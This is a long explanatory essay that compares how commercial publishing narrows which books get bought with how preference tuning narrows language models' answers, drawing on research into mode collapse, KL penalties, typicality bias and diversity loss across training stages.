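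Comps may have less power than this suggests. Verso Books' *Bad Nostalgia* agrees that they enforce conservatism but says that everyone fudges them. If an agent can call almost anything "like Sally Rooney", the comparison may only justify a decision the editor has made on other grounds. Still, even a fudged comp has to name a book that sold. *How to come up with good comp titles for your book* (Bransford, 2026) also notes that comps were once mandatory only in non-fiction proposals but have become increasingly crucial for fiction.

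The biggest profits also come from books whose success nobody forecast. Madeline McIntosh, who then ran Penguin Random House in the US, testified that titles such as *Where the Crawdads Sing*, *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Gone Girl* and *The Girl on the Train* outsold expectations by so much that they delivered most of the company's profit. A publisher that bought only safe imitations would miss such books, so publishers have a good commercial reason to buy a variety of books. But a surprise hit soon becomes a comp itself. *Gone Girl* came out in 2012, and when *The Girl on the Train* appeared in 2015, reviewers and booksellers presented it as the next *Gone Girl*.

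### Whose books publishers bought

Most of the evidence on who lost out concerns authors' race, because it is easier to count authors than to classify stories. Richard Jean So's *Redlining Culture* (2020) covers American fiction from 1950 to 2000, with Random House as its main case, though So couldn't get a complete list of the publisher's novels from the company itself. *A deep dive into racial inequality in the literary world*, in McGill News, summarises the results.

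So's team then widened the count for the *New York Times*. According to the method quoted by BookBrowse (2020), the team took 8,004 works of fiction by 4,010 authors from some of the most prolific publishers, leaving out any book that fewer than ten libraries held or that had no digital edition. The team could identify the author's race for 7,124 of these books, and ArtsJournal's *By The Numbers* (2020) quotes the result for that group. Sinykin and So later did the same count for 1,730 novels that four of the five largest publishers released between 2019 and 2023. The latest figures on people who work in the industry come from Lee & Low Books' *The 2023 Lee & Low Diversity Baseline Survey Results*, which had 8,644 responses from publishers, literary agencies and review journals.

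| Group | White share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random House authors, 1950–2000 | 97% | McGill News |
| Novelists on bestseller lists, 1950–2000 | 98% | McGill News |
| Fiction from large publishers, 1950–2018 | 95% | ArtsJournal |
| The 500 most-used comps, 2013–2019 | over 95% | Sinykin and So |
| Fiction from four large publishers, 2019 and 2023 | 88%, then 75% | Sinykin and So |
| Publishing staff, 2015 and 2023 | 79%, then 72.5% | Lee & Low Books |

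For comparison, 75.1% of the US population was white in 2000. The gap is too large for small errors in classification to explain, but the counts don't show who submitted manuscripts, so they can't distinguish rejection by publishers from earlier barriers, such as the cost of an education. The Spectator's *Tallying race in post-war American fiction* quotes a review by Mordechai Levy-Eichel and Daniel Scheinerman, who object that So's *Redlining Culture* takes its titles from one elite publisher and has no baseline for its comparisons. They also say the book's computer analysis of the novels' language, which it uses to show that Black characters tend to be stereotyped and unchanging, is full of errors. The wider count for the *New York Times* answers the objection about using one publisher, at least for the main figure, but not the other objections.

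The change after 2019 is the best evidence on cause. By Publishers Lunch's summary, novels by Black authors rose from 4% to 9% of the total and those by other authors of colour from 9% to 16%. Publishers wanted bestsellers just as much in 2023 as in 2019, and they still used comps, but editors' beliefs about the market changed after the murder of George Floyd and the protests of 2020. Roberts described "an awareness of a market for writers of color" that had been missing before. The wish for hits therefore produced a list that was 95% white only in combination with a belief, which Sinykin and So describe as an industry consensus, that the main buyers of books are white women aged 35 to 60. Hollywood's casting figures suggest something similar about studio executives.

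A change in the overall workforce can't account for most of the change in the books. In the staff survey, the white share of staff fell only from 76% to 72.5% between 2019 and 2023, while the white share of novels fell by 13 points. Even the small fall in the staff figure is uncertain, because only 36% of those who received the survey answered and different companies took part each time. Individual hires may matter more than the overall makeup of the staff. Random House published more Black authors while Toni Morrison was an editor there, from the late 1960s to 1983, but soon afterwards fell back to about one Black novelist a year.

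An author's race reveals little about what a book is like, but Sinykin and So also list changes in the stories. Black novelists had long published mainly historical novels, family sagas, romance and satire. In recent years large publishers have brought out more of their horror, thrillers, fantasy and science fiction, as well as campus novels and novels about rock bands, two genres that had been almost exclusively white. Sinykin and So doubted that the change would last. In earlier cycles, publishers bought books by authors of colour, marketed them badly, and took the weak sales as proof that there was no demand. They tended to lose interest after about four years. In May 2024 Penguin Random House dismissed Lisa Lucas, the first person of colour to run its Pantheon and Schocken imprints. Some publishers had already concluded from early sales that the market was saturated.

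### Conglomerates and non-profits

Many critics blame corporate ownership for narrowing what publishers bought. Until the 1960s most American publishers were independent and fairly small. Then large corporations bought them. The first to buy Random House was RCA, an electronics and broadcasting company, in 1965. By 2021 five groups, known as the Big Five, held nearly 60% of the market for general books.

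In *Big Fiction* (2023), Dan Sinykin argues that this changed fiction itself. According to Bagherli's summary in *Reading Literary Success*, publishers gave less weight to what they considered literary value and more to calculations based on the sales of comparable books. Sinykin treats a novel as the product of a system of agents, editors, marketers and booksellers, and argues that literary novelists adapted to it, for instance by borrowing plots from popular genres. One of his examples is Cormac McCarthy, whose violent, difficult novels Random House published for two decades, although none sold more than about 5,000 copies in hardcover. McCarthy then got a powerful agent and a new editor, and in 1992 published *All the Pretty Horses*, a more romantic western that became a bestseller.

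The example also counts against a simple version of the argument, because a corporation owned Random House the whole time it published McCarthy at a loss. The older system wasn't very open either. Bagherli notes that editors used to favour authors from their own social circles, and So found that Random House was about as white before the corporate takeovers as after them. Sinykin also reads some novels as veiled accounts of their authors' dealings with corporate publishing. This is hard to test, because a determined reader could interpret almost any story about a person and an institution that way.

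Nevertheless, So suspects that conglomerates made things worse. Literary Hub's *The Inertia of Whiteness in the World of Postwar Publishing*, an excerpt from *Redlining Culture*, suggests that publishers came to favor a few likely bestsellers or prizewinners each season over midlist authors, who sell between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a book. One or two celebrated Black novelists would then have stood in for a much larger group. So calls this only a possible explanation, and he had no data on sales or advances to test it. In an interview with The Nation, *The History of Publishing Is a History of Racial Inequality*, he says he speculates about the harm conglomerates do.

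Literary Hub's excerpt also gives the opposite view, held by the sociologist Michael Schudson. Corporate owners had to reach new readers to grow, and they left gaps in the market that small presses could fill. Random House hired Morrison at the height of the takeovers, partly to reach a growing Black readership. Corporate ownership also brought more women novelists to its list. This resembles the theory that a single owner of several radio stations will serve different tastes. But So's data show that Random House's interest in Black fiction was brief.

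Merging publishers may also hurt unusual books by reducing the number of editors who judge them independently. Sally Kim, who ran the Putnam imprint, testified that it takes only "one passionate editor at another imprint" to win a book away from a rival. If each editor has a 5% chance of loving an odd manuscript, 20 editors give it a 64% chance of finding a home, and ten give it 40%. A merger need not reduce the number of editors, and Penguin Random House has close to 100 imprints. But the court found that its imprints often coordinated their bids, and editors who rely on the same comps don't judge manuscripts entirely independently. Friedman, in *IMHO the DOJ vs PRH decision reflects our socio-political moment*, doubts that blocking this merger saved much, because the industry had consolidated decades earlier and the case concerned authors with unusually large advances.

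Smaller and non-profit presses take many of the books that conglomerates don't want. According to slides the US Department of Justice showed at the trial, publishers outside the Big Five had 9% of contracts for expected top sellers in 2019–2021 but 45% of all other contracts in the sample. Non-profits such as Graywolf and Coffee House, both in Minneapolis, can publish a book that loses money if donors and foundations cover the loss. Graywolf's list would look very different from Random House's, according to So. But a press that depends on funders also has to satisfy their tastes.

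The Big Five treat small publishers as what the court called a "farm team", and sign authors who have proved themselves there. Percival Everett spent most of two decades with Graywolf. His novel *Erasure*, which a university press published in 2001, mocks publishers who want Black authors to write stereotypically "Black" books. In 2024 Doubleday, part of Penguin Random House, published his novel *James*, which won the National Book Award and the Pulitzer Prize. Penguin Random House gave the book a reach that Graywolf would have struggled to match, but smaller presses had first supported Everett through years of modest sales.

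Literary agents may narrow the range of books before any editor sees a manuscript. Keen On's *Middlewomen*, an interview with McGrath about her 2026 book *Middlemen*, reports that 25 agents represent more than half of this century's prizewinning novelists. Access to prestige is therefore concentrated, though 25 agents with different tastes could still choose varied books.

### Books that publishers passed over

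Self-publishing offers a partial test of publishers' judgement, because it lets readers buy books that publishers never chose. After Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in 2007, an author could put a book on sale worldwide at almost no cost. Bowker, which issues book identification numbers in the US, counted more than 2.6 million self-published titles in 2023, compared with fewer than 600,000 from traditional publishers. Many e-books have no such number, so the true gap is wider. (Books written by AI make recent title counts a poor guide to how many people are writing.)

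Joel Waldfogel, who argued that cheaper production had enriched film, made a similar case for books with the economist Imke Reimers. In *Storming the Gatekeepers* (2015), they searched *USA Today*'s weekly bestseller list for books that had started out self-published. By the early 2010s, these made up about a tenth of the list and a much larger share of its romance titles. If publishers had recognized every book with a large audience, almost none of the bestsellers would have started out self-published. Not all of these authors had tried to find a publisher, and low prices helped their books sell, so the figure overstates how many hits editors rejected. It still shows that many popular books could reach readers without an editor's approval.

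*Fifty Shades of Grey*, one of the surprise hits McIntosh named at the trial, began as online fan fiction, and a tiny Australian press sold it before a Random House imprint bought it in 2012. Matt Dinniman self-published *Dungeon Crawler Carl* in 2020. Its hero fights through a deadly televised game with his ex-girlfriend's cat, so an editor at a large publisher would have had trouble finding a comparable title. Penguin Random House began reissuing the series in 2024, after it had its own sales record.

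The court, by contrast, held that self-publishing "is not a significant factor" in the industry, because self-published books rarely appear in print and their authors can't pay themselves an advance or get much press attention. The court was asking whether self-publishing was a real alternative for authors who expect large advances, not whether it adds to what people can read. An author who needs an income while writing a demanding novel for three years gains little from free distribution.

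Online shops also made obscure books easier to buy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that in 2000 about 40% of Amazon's book sales came from titles outside its top 100,000, about the number a large bookshop stocked. So the range of books people bought could widen even if publishers' choices didn't. But self-publishing also pushes authors towards popular formulas. Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors by the number of pages customers read, which favours fast-moving series and pays very little for a short experimental novel.

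Book sales remain extremely concentrated at the top. In January 2025 Rebecca Yarros's *Onyx Storm*, the third book in a romance series about dragon riders, sold more than 2.7 million copies in its first week, the fastest start for an adult novel in 20 years. Its publisher, Entangled, is outside the Big Five, though one of them, Macmillan, distributes its books.

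## Why does training on approval concentrate a model's answers?

Publishers' lists stay fairly varied partly because nobody knows which books will sell. Preference tuning involves little of that uncertainty, because a reward model gives every answer a definite score and training moves the assistant towards the best-scoring answers, even when they score only slightly higher than the others. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked five times for a joke about cars and each time told the same one, about a car that got a flat tyre because it "ran over a fork in the road". Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones.

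Part of the reason is mathematical and would apply whatever the raters preferred. The other part is a suspected preference among raters for familiar text, which would help determine which answer the model converges on.

### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

Training with a reward model balances a high score against the KL penalty, the cost of moving away from the reference model. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, q(y) for the tuned model's probability of giving it, and r(y) for its score. Training tries to maximise the average, over the tuned model's answers, of

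r(y) − β × log(q(y)/p(y))

The logarithm is zero if tuning has not changed an answer's probability, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely. The developer chooses β, which sets how strict the penalty is.

The best possible q follows from a short argument. Suppose this quantity were higher for one answer than for another. Shifting a little probability towards the higher one would then raise the average, so the model could still improve. At the optimum, therefore, the quantity must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

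q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, work out the right-hand side for every answer and divide each result by the total. Direct preference optimisation, the shortcut that skips the reward model, aims at the same optimum.

The formula multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.02 it becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other.

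Suppose the reference model uses each of the ten metaphors for memory 10% of the time, and that "an attic" scores 1.0 while the other nine score 0.9 each.

| β | Odds of the attic against any one rival | Attic's share of answers | Effective number of metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 11% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 23% | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 45% | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 94% | 1.4 |

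A gap of 0.1 can reflect a very slight preference. If the scores come straight from the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the attic over a given rival 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model would favour the attic by the same odds as the raters do. At β = 0.02, it would favour the attic by those odds raised to the fiftieth power. The exponential also magnifies errors, so the tuned model would favour the attic just as strongly if the reward model had overrated it by 0.1.

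GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself can cause collapse. The formula describes what a perfect optimiser would produce with unlimited computing power, so a model can collapse even without the optimisation failures people often blame, such as exploring too few alternatives. At β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a rating gap of 0.1 makes the better-rated answer more than 10⁴³ times likelier, so developers who use those settings are training the model to collapse, whether or not they realise it.

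*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, because exp(r/β) is never zero. This rules out a total collapse, but the guarantee has no practical value when β is small, because a user who asks for a metaphor a thousand times will never see one whose odds are 10⁴³ to 1 against.

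### Equal scores do not bring equal chances

Giving equally good answers equal scores does not make them equally likely. The exponential term is then the same for all of them and cancels out, so the tuned model keeps the odds they had in the reference model, even when raters have no preference. If the reference model produced "attic" 15 times as often as "tide", the tuned model would too, whatever the value of β.

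GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case like this by training a small language model to pick a random number, either 1 or 2, where either answer earned full reward. Across a range of β values and repeated runs, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, since at the optimum the model would still give both answers.

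Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the concentration to the path training takes toward the optimum. Suppose a model gives one good answer 40% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. Both good answers beat the average by the same margin, but training uses the answers the model produces, so it reinforces the more common one twice as often. That answer then becomes even more common and is reinforced more often still.

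Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which slightly overstates the case when answers are exactly tied. In their equation, the push towards an answer depends on how far it beats the average, so the push weakens as the bad answers disappear. A KL penalty also pulls the good answers back towards their starting odds, though only weakly if β is small. Still, in their test on a simple grid world with four equally rewarded regions, a standard training method put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for trying different things.

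More ratings would not help either, because they would only make the estimates of the same scores more precise. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, contrast training on approval with supervised fine-tuning, which aims to match the full spread of the example answers. Before their fine-tuning, three of the four chat models they tested gave matching answers to the same survey question 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' answers were more varied than people's at first, and fine-tuning reduced that variety.

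So a model trained on approval gives less varied answers than one trained to imitate, even if both kinds of training work perfectly. If ten writers use ten different metaphors, a perfect imitator uses all ten, while a model tuned perfectly on ratings mostly uses the highest-rated one. Real supervised fine-tuning can still narrow a model's answers, for instance if the examples are few or similar.

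### Why forward KL is no simple cure

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers, so the penalty is small when the tuned model stops producing an answer altogether. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, and its penalty grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of producing one of those answers approaches zero. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and some researchers have switched to forward KL hoping to keep more variety.

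The textbook description applies to fitting one distribution to another when the fit can't be exact. In preference tuning, the penalty competes with a reward, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the result. With forward KL, the optimum is

q(y) = β × p(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number above the highest score makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is small, Λ lies only just above the highest score. The best-rated answer then has a tiny denominator and takes most of the probability.

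In the example of the ten metaphors at β = 0.02, forward KL gives the attic 82% of the answers instead of 94%, and an effective number of 2.3 instead of 1.4. At β = 0.001 the attic gets 99%. Forward KL is gentler here, then, but it doesn't prevent collapse, and answers with equal scores still keep the odds they had in the reference model. How much variety survives depends more on β and on the gaps between scores than on which way round the penalty runs. (GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards instead.)

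### Why the winner may be the familiar answer

Nothing described so far favours bland answers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer that scores 1.0 starts out about a seventh as likely as one that scores 0.75. Training makes the higher-scoring answer the more likely of the two only if β is below roughly 0.13. If raters loved strange poems, the same training would make a model produce one strange poem over and over, much as OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style led its models to keep using goblins in their metaphors.

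Zhang and colleagues argue that raters usually prefer familiar, predictable text among answers of equal merit, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on well-known findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To put this into the mathematics, they need a measure of familiarity, and they use the probability that a base model gives to the text. A base model has learned to predict an enormous amount of writing, so text it finds likely should resemble what people have often read. They then split the reward into two parts:

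r(y) = true merit + α × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of producing answer y, and α measures how much raters favour familiar answers. If α is zero, they judge answers only on merit.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a neat result. The familiarity term becomes exp(α × log p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains one p(y), so together they make

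q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(true merit/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. Suppose a story has three endings that raters consider equal in merit, and the base model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ = 3. The cubes of the three shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total gives the trained model's shares, about 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of endings falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

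The effect is strongest where many answers are equally good, as in jokes and stories. Familiarity matters less in arithmetic, where answers are either right or wrong.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

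The answer with the higher relative likelihood tended to win. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Moving an answer from one standard deviation below average in relative likelihood to one above raised its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

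They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The models rated the preferred answer as more likely 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so good answers might simply be more likely. In one dataset, the ratings also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

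Even the main test is incomplete, because it measures an answer's merit only by its correctness. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance to the question. If clearer answers are also more predictable, α partly measures a sensible preference for clarity. That preference would still concentrate the model's answers, but calling it a bias would be misleading.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). If raters respond to that average and every answer is 200 tokens long, the formula's α should be 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.02, γ is only about 1.14, and the three story endings go from 50%, 30% and 20% to roughly 52%, 29% and 18%. At β = 0.001, γ is about 3.9 and the leading ending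 gets around 86%. The test is good evidence that α is positive for this kind of rating, but typicality bias could account for anything from a slight narrowing to a severe one.

A smaller mismatch is that the derivation uses the base model both to measure familiarity and as the reference for the KL penalty, whereas in practice the reference is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The familiarity term would still favour conventional text, but it would sharpen the fine-tuned model's distribution instead of the base model's.

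### Does the bias extend to creative writing?

The probability a base model assigns to a phrase is a rough guide to how fresh readers find it. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examined 605 expressions that readers had judged creative. Surprising wording predicted creativity, but about a quarter of the creative expressions were less surprising than average, and the great majority of very unusual expressions weren't creative. Writers can make something new out of ordinary words, so a rater who rewards ordinary words doesn't necessarily reject new ideas.

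HelpSteer's raters were also judging how helpful an assistant was, and people may want other things from a story. *Between Predictability and Randomness* (2025) summarises research on music and product design in which people tended to prefer intermediate complexity, though individuals differed strongly. If taste in fiction follows the same pattern, a single α is the wrong model. Raters would penalise both gibberish and cliché, and training on their approval would favour something in between.

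*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gives some support to this view. Sui had 28 models continue professionally written short stories and compared each model's next sentence with the writer's. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as hard for the model to predict as its own. That figure is inflated because a model's own text is easy for it to predict, but the writers' sentences were also less predictable on measures that correct for this. The gap was wider for stories from *The New Yorker* than for stories from writing workshops. Less predictable writing also tended to get higher quality scores, though the gains shrank at the extreme.

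Whether this counts against typicality bias depends on who does the rating. If ordinary raters judge stories as a *New Yorker* editor would, α for fiction could be close to zero or even negative. If they don't, tuning on their approval would move models away from the kind of writing those editors publish. Sui's comparison doesn't show which is true, because it measures stories, not the choices of the people who supply preference data.

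Models now do some of the rating too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two stories, testing the versions from each stage of training. The OLMo-2 judges leaned slightly towards the more predictable story and the Zephyr judges slightly away from it, but most of these leanings were too small to distinguish from zero.

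Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable, but the best estimate is that it shifted their preferences as judges towards predictable stories by less than one percentage point. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only ten prompts, so they couldn't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Still, post-training doesn't seem to make AI raters strongly prefer predictable stories.

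Training also made the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the two stories. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic competence check, and one chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A laboratory that used such a judge to reward creativity could end up concentrating its model's answers on incoherent text, which would be much worse than cliché.

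### How close real training gets to the optimum

These formulas all describe the end point of training, but developers usually stop well before it and can also choose a larger β. In a more realistic experiment than the task with 1s and 2s, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on everyday user prompts with a reward model's scores, using two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average number of distinct answers on a set of creative questions went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, changes well within the margin of error. Variety in meaning fell by about 12%, while variety in wording rose by 20% or more.

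That is far from the collapse the formula predicts for small β. But the model had already been post-trained, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began.

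## How much variety do models lose in training, and is preference tuning to blame?

Developers often save a copy of a model after each stage of training, and researchers can compare the copies to see where variety disappears. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.) They fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA 7B, on Reddit posts paired with summaries, then trained it further with a reward model based on about 64,000 choices that paid contractors had made between summaries. Both versions summarised each of 500 posts 16 times.

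After reinforcement learning, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike, in wording and in meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into one style. The reward model's scoring can't fully explain that style. When Kirk and colleagues had the fine-tuned version write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest, summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before.

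In these experiments, strengthening the KL penalty by raising β lowered both quality and variety. In the formula for the optimum, a very large β returns the model to its starting point, with its original variety, so real training can behave quite differently from the formula.

The comparison began after supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't show how much variety that stage had already removed. Summaries also leave little room for invention. A test on general instructions showed no meaningful difference between the versions, perhaps because the measures work poorly on long answers. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) reported in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning and the reward stage have different effects on the variety of a model's next-word predictions and on the variety of its finished answers. Which stage appears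 responsible for the loss can therefore depend on what a researcher measures.

### Tuned models against their base

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 model with Meta's chat version and with three saved stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe that starts from the same base.

They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each model. Meta's chat version gave 7 most of the time. The base model's answers were far more evenly spread, but 7 was still the most common. People also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number, so the base model may have learned the pattern from human text, and post-training then exaggerated it.

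The base model's lists of ten such numbers most often contained three repeats, as truly random lists do. The tuned models' lists most often contained none, so they looked more varied, but each number was easier to guess from the ones before it.

In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random wins six times in seven, which gives a score of 71 (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses). The larger base model scored 51. Its score fell to 6 after supervised fine-tuning and to −30 after preference tuning, so both stages made the model much more predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the score fell from −15 to −21 after supervised fine-tuning and then to −34 after preference tuning, so preference tuning caused more of the drop.

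West and Potts also held small poetry contests. Each had 15 four-line poems on an everyday topic such as coffee, five from each of three models. People judged the poems separately on originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. One of its coffee poems ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a tuned model called coffee "a soothing friend". Overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

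Four topics are too few to show much about taste, and the base model won one of the contests for overall preference. But the judges were people rather than an AI, and the result fits typicality bias. Training on these judges' choices would have favoured the soothing poems.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked more specifically at the preference stage. They used models to simulate populations of people, and compared the variation within each simulated person's answers to the variation across the whole population. On two tasks with plentiful human data, no model was as diverse as people. Models tuned on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than counterparts trained only to follow instructions from examples.

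### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of variety by training stage. Their comparison of stories by versions of Olmo 3 was part of a larger study, which tested 13 versions of the model on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming and contested questions of value, with 16 answers per prompt.

Two lines of Olmo 3 go through the same stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The table shows how much each stage added to or took from variety in meaning, as a percentage of what the base model had. (Rounding means that some rows don't add up exactly.)

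| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

Preference tuning removed little variety in the Think line, where supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of it. That fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by only two other models, and it left 38% of the base model's variety. The Instruct line starts from this fine-tuned model. Further fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources brought variety back to 62%. Preference tuning then removed 23 of those 62 points, or more than a third.

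Each stage's share of the loss also depends on the task. When Instruct summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, supervised fine-tuning removed 20% of the base model's variety and preference tuning removed 53%. With stories, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's 16 stories had an effective number of 6.9, Instruct's had 3.2 after supervised fine-tuning, and both lines ended at about 2.6. Most of the improvement in the stories also came during supervised fine-tuning. An AI judge preferred Instruct's stories to the base model's 93% of the time after that stage and 97% of the time at the end.

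Six other versions skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and practically all of it on stories. Under the formula for the optimum, training without a KL penalty leads to complete collapse. These versions were trained without one, yet those rewarded for correct programs still kept about 90% of the base model's variety on programming tasks.

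That doesn't mean developers can drop the first two stages. These models' rewards had nothing to do with fiction, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. They solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, to test whether it was making answers more similar. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task, and that the loss must therefore lie in what the model learned. This doesn't fit their figures for summaries. Without reasoning, the average distance between Think's summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, although the summaries also got much worse.

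### Is the sameness already in the base model?

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training mostly brings out preferences the base model already has. The researchers gave Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers describe the later increase in similarity as modest.

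It looks larger as a share of the variety that was left. Subtracting the similarity scores from 1 gives the average distance between answers.

| Model | Distance after supervised fine-tuning | Distance after preference tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | −15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | −13% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | −33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | −32% |

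Preference tuning removed about a third of the remaining variety in Tülu. But the requests with the most similar answers after supervised fine-tuning nearly always had the most similar answers at the end of training too, so the later stages seem to have strengthened existing tendencies.

To find out where those habits came from, Fortier and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph and doubt as a shadow. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of the answers, though it didn't appear in the 30 training metaphors.

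Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1–12%. The model did not pick up deliberately odd food metaphors at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", it still usually wrote about a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

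Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is too strong, because fine-tuning did introduce the sandwich once they repeated the example five to seven times among roughly a thousand. The 30 metaphors came from Claude, a fully post-trained model, so training on them may have passed on some of an assistant's manner along with the format.

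Their tests of base models don't have this problem, because they involve no training. Three base models completed "Here is a metaphor about time" in varied ways, including one comparison of time to a rubber band. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers much more alike. Time was then a river in 87% of Llama's answers, and a thief in 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen3's.

Base models may have learned this from chatbots, since recent training text contains plenty of chatbot output. But the effect didn't require an assistant's greeting. When the request followed three well-known metaphors about other topics instead, Llama wrote "river" 82% of the time. With three less conventional examples, the share fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers used neither a river nor a thief.

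So the base model can produce the cliché and many alternatives, and the context determines which appear. Training can also change which metaphor is most common. With the assistant's greeting, base Llama most often compared language to a bridge and nostalgia to a time machine. After supervised fine-tuning, it most often compared language to a map and nostalgia to a photograph.

### How much of the loss comes from approval?

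The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Karouzos and colleagues measure the loss of variety from a base model that continues text freely, so supervised fine-tuning has a lot of variety to remove. Fortier and colleagues start their comparison of training stages after supervised fine-tuning. They also show that a few words of context can make a base model nearly as repetitive as a tuned one. Both studies can be right if the base model already has a conventional way of answering, among many others, and supervised fine-tuning makes it the default.

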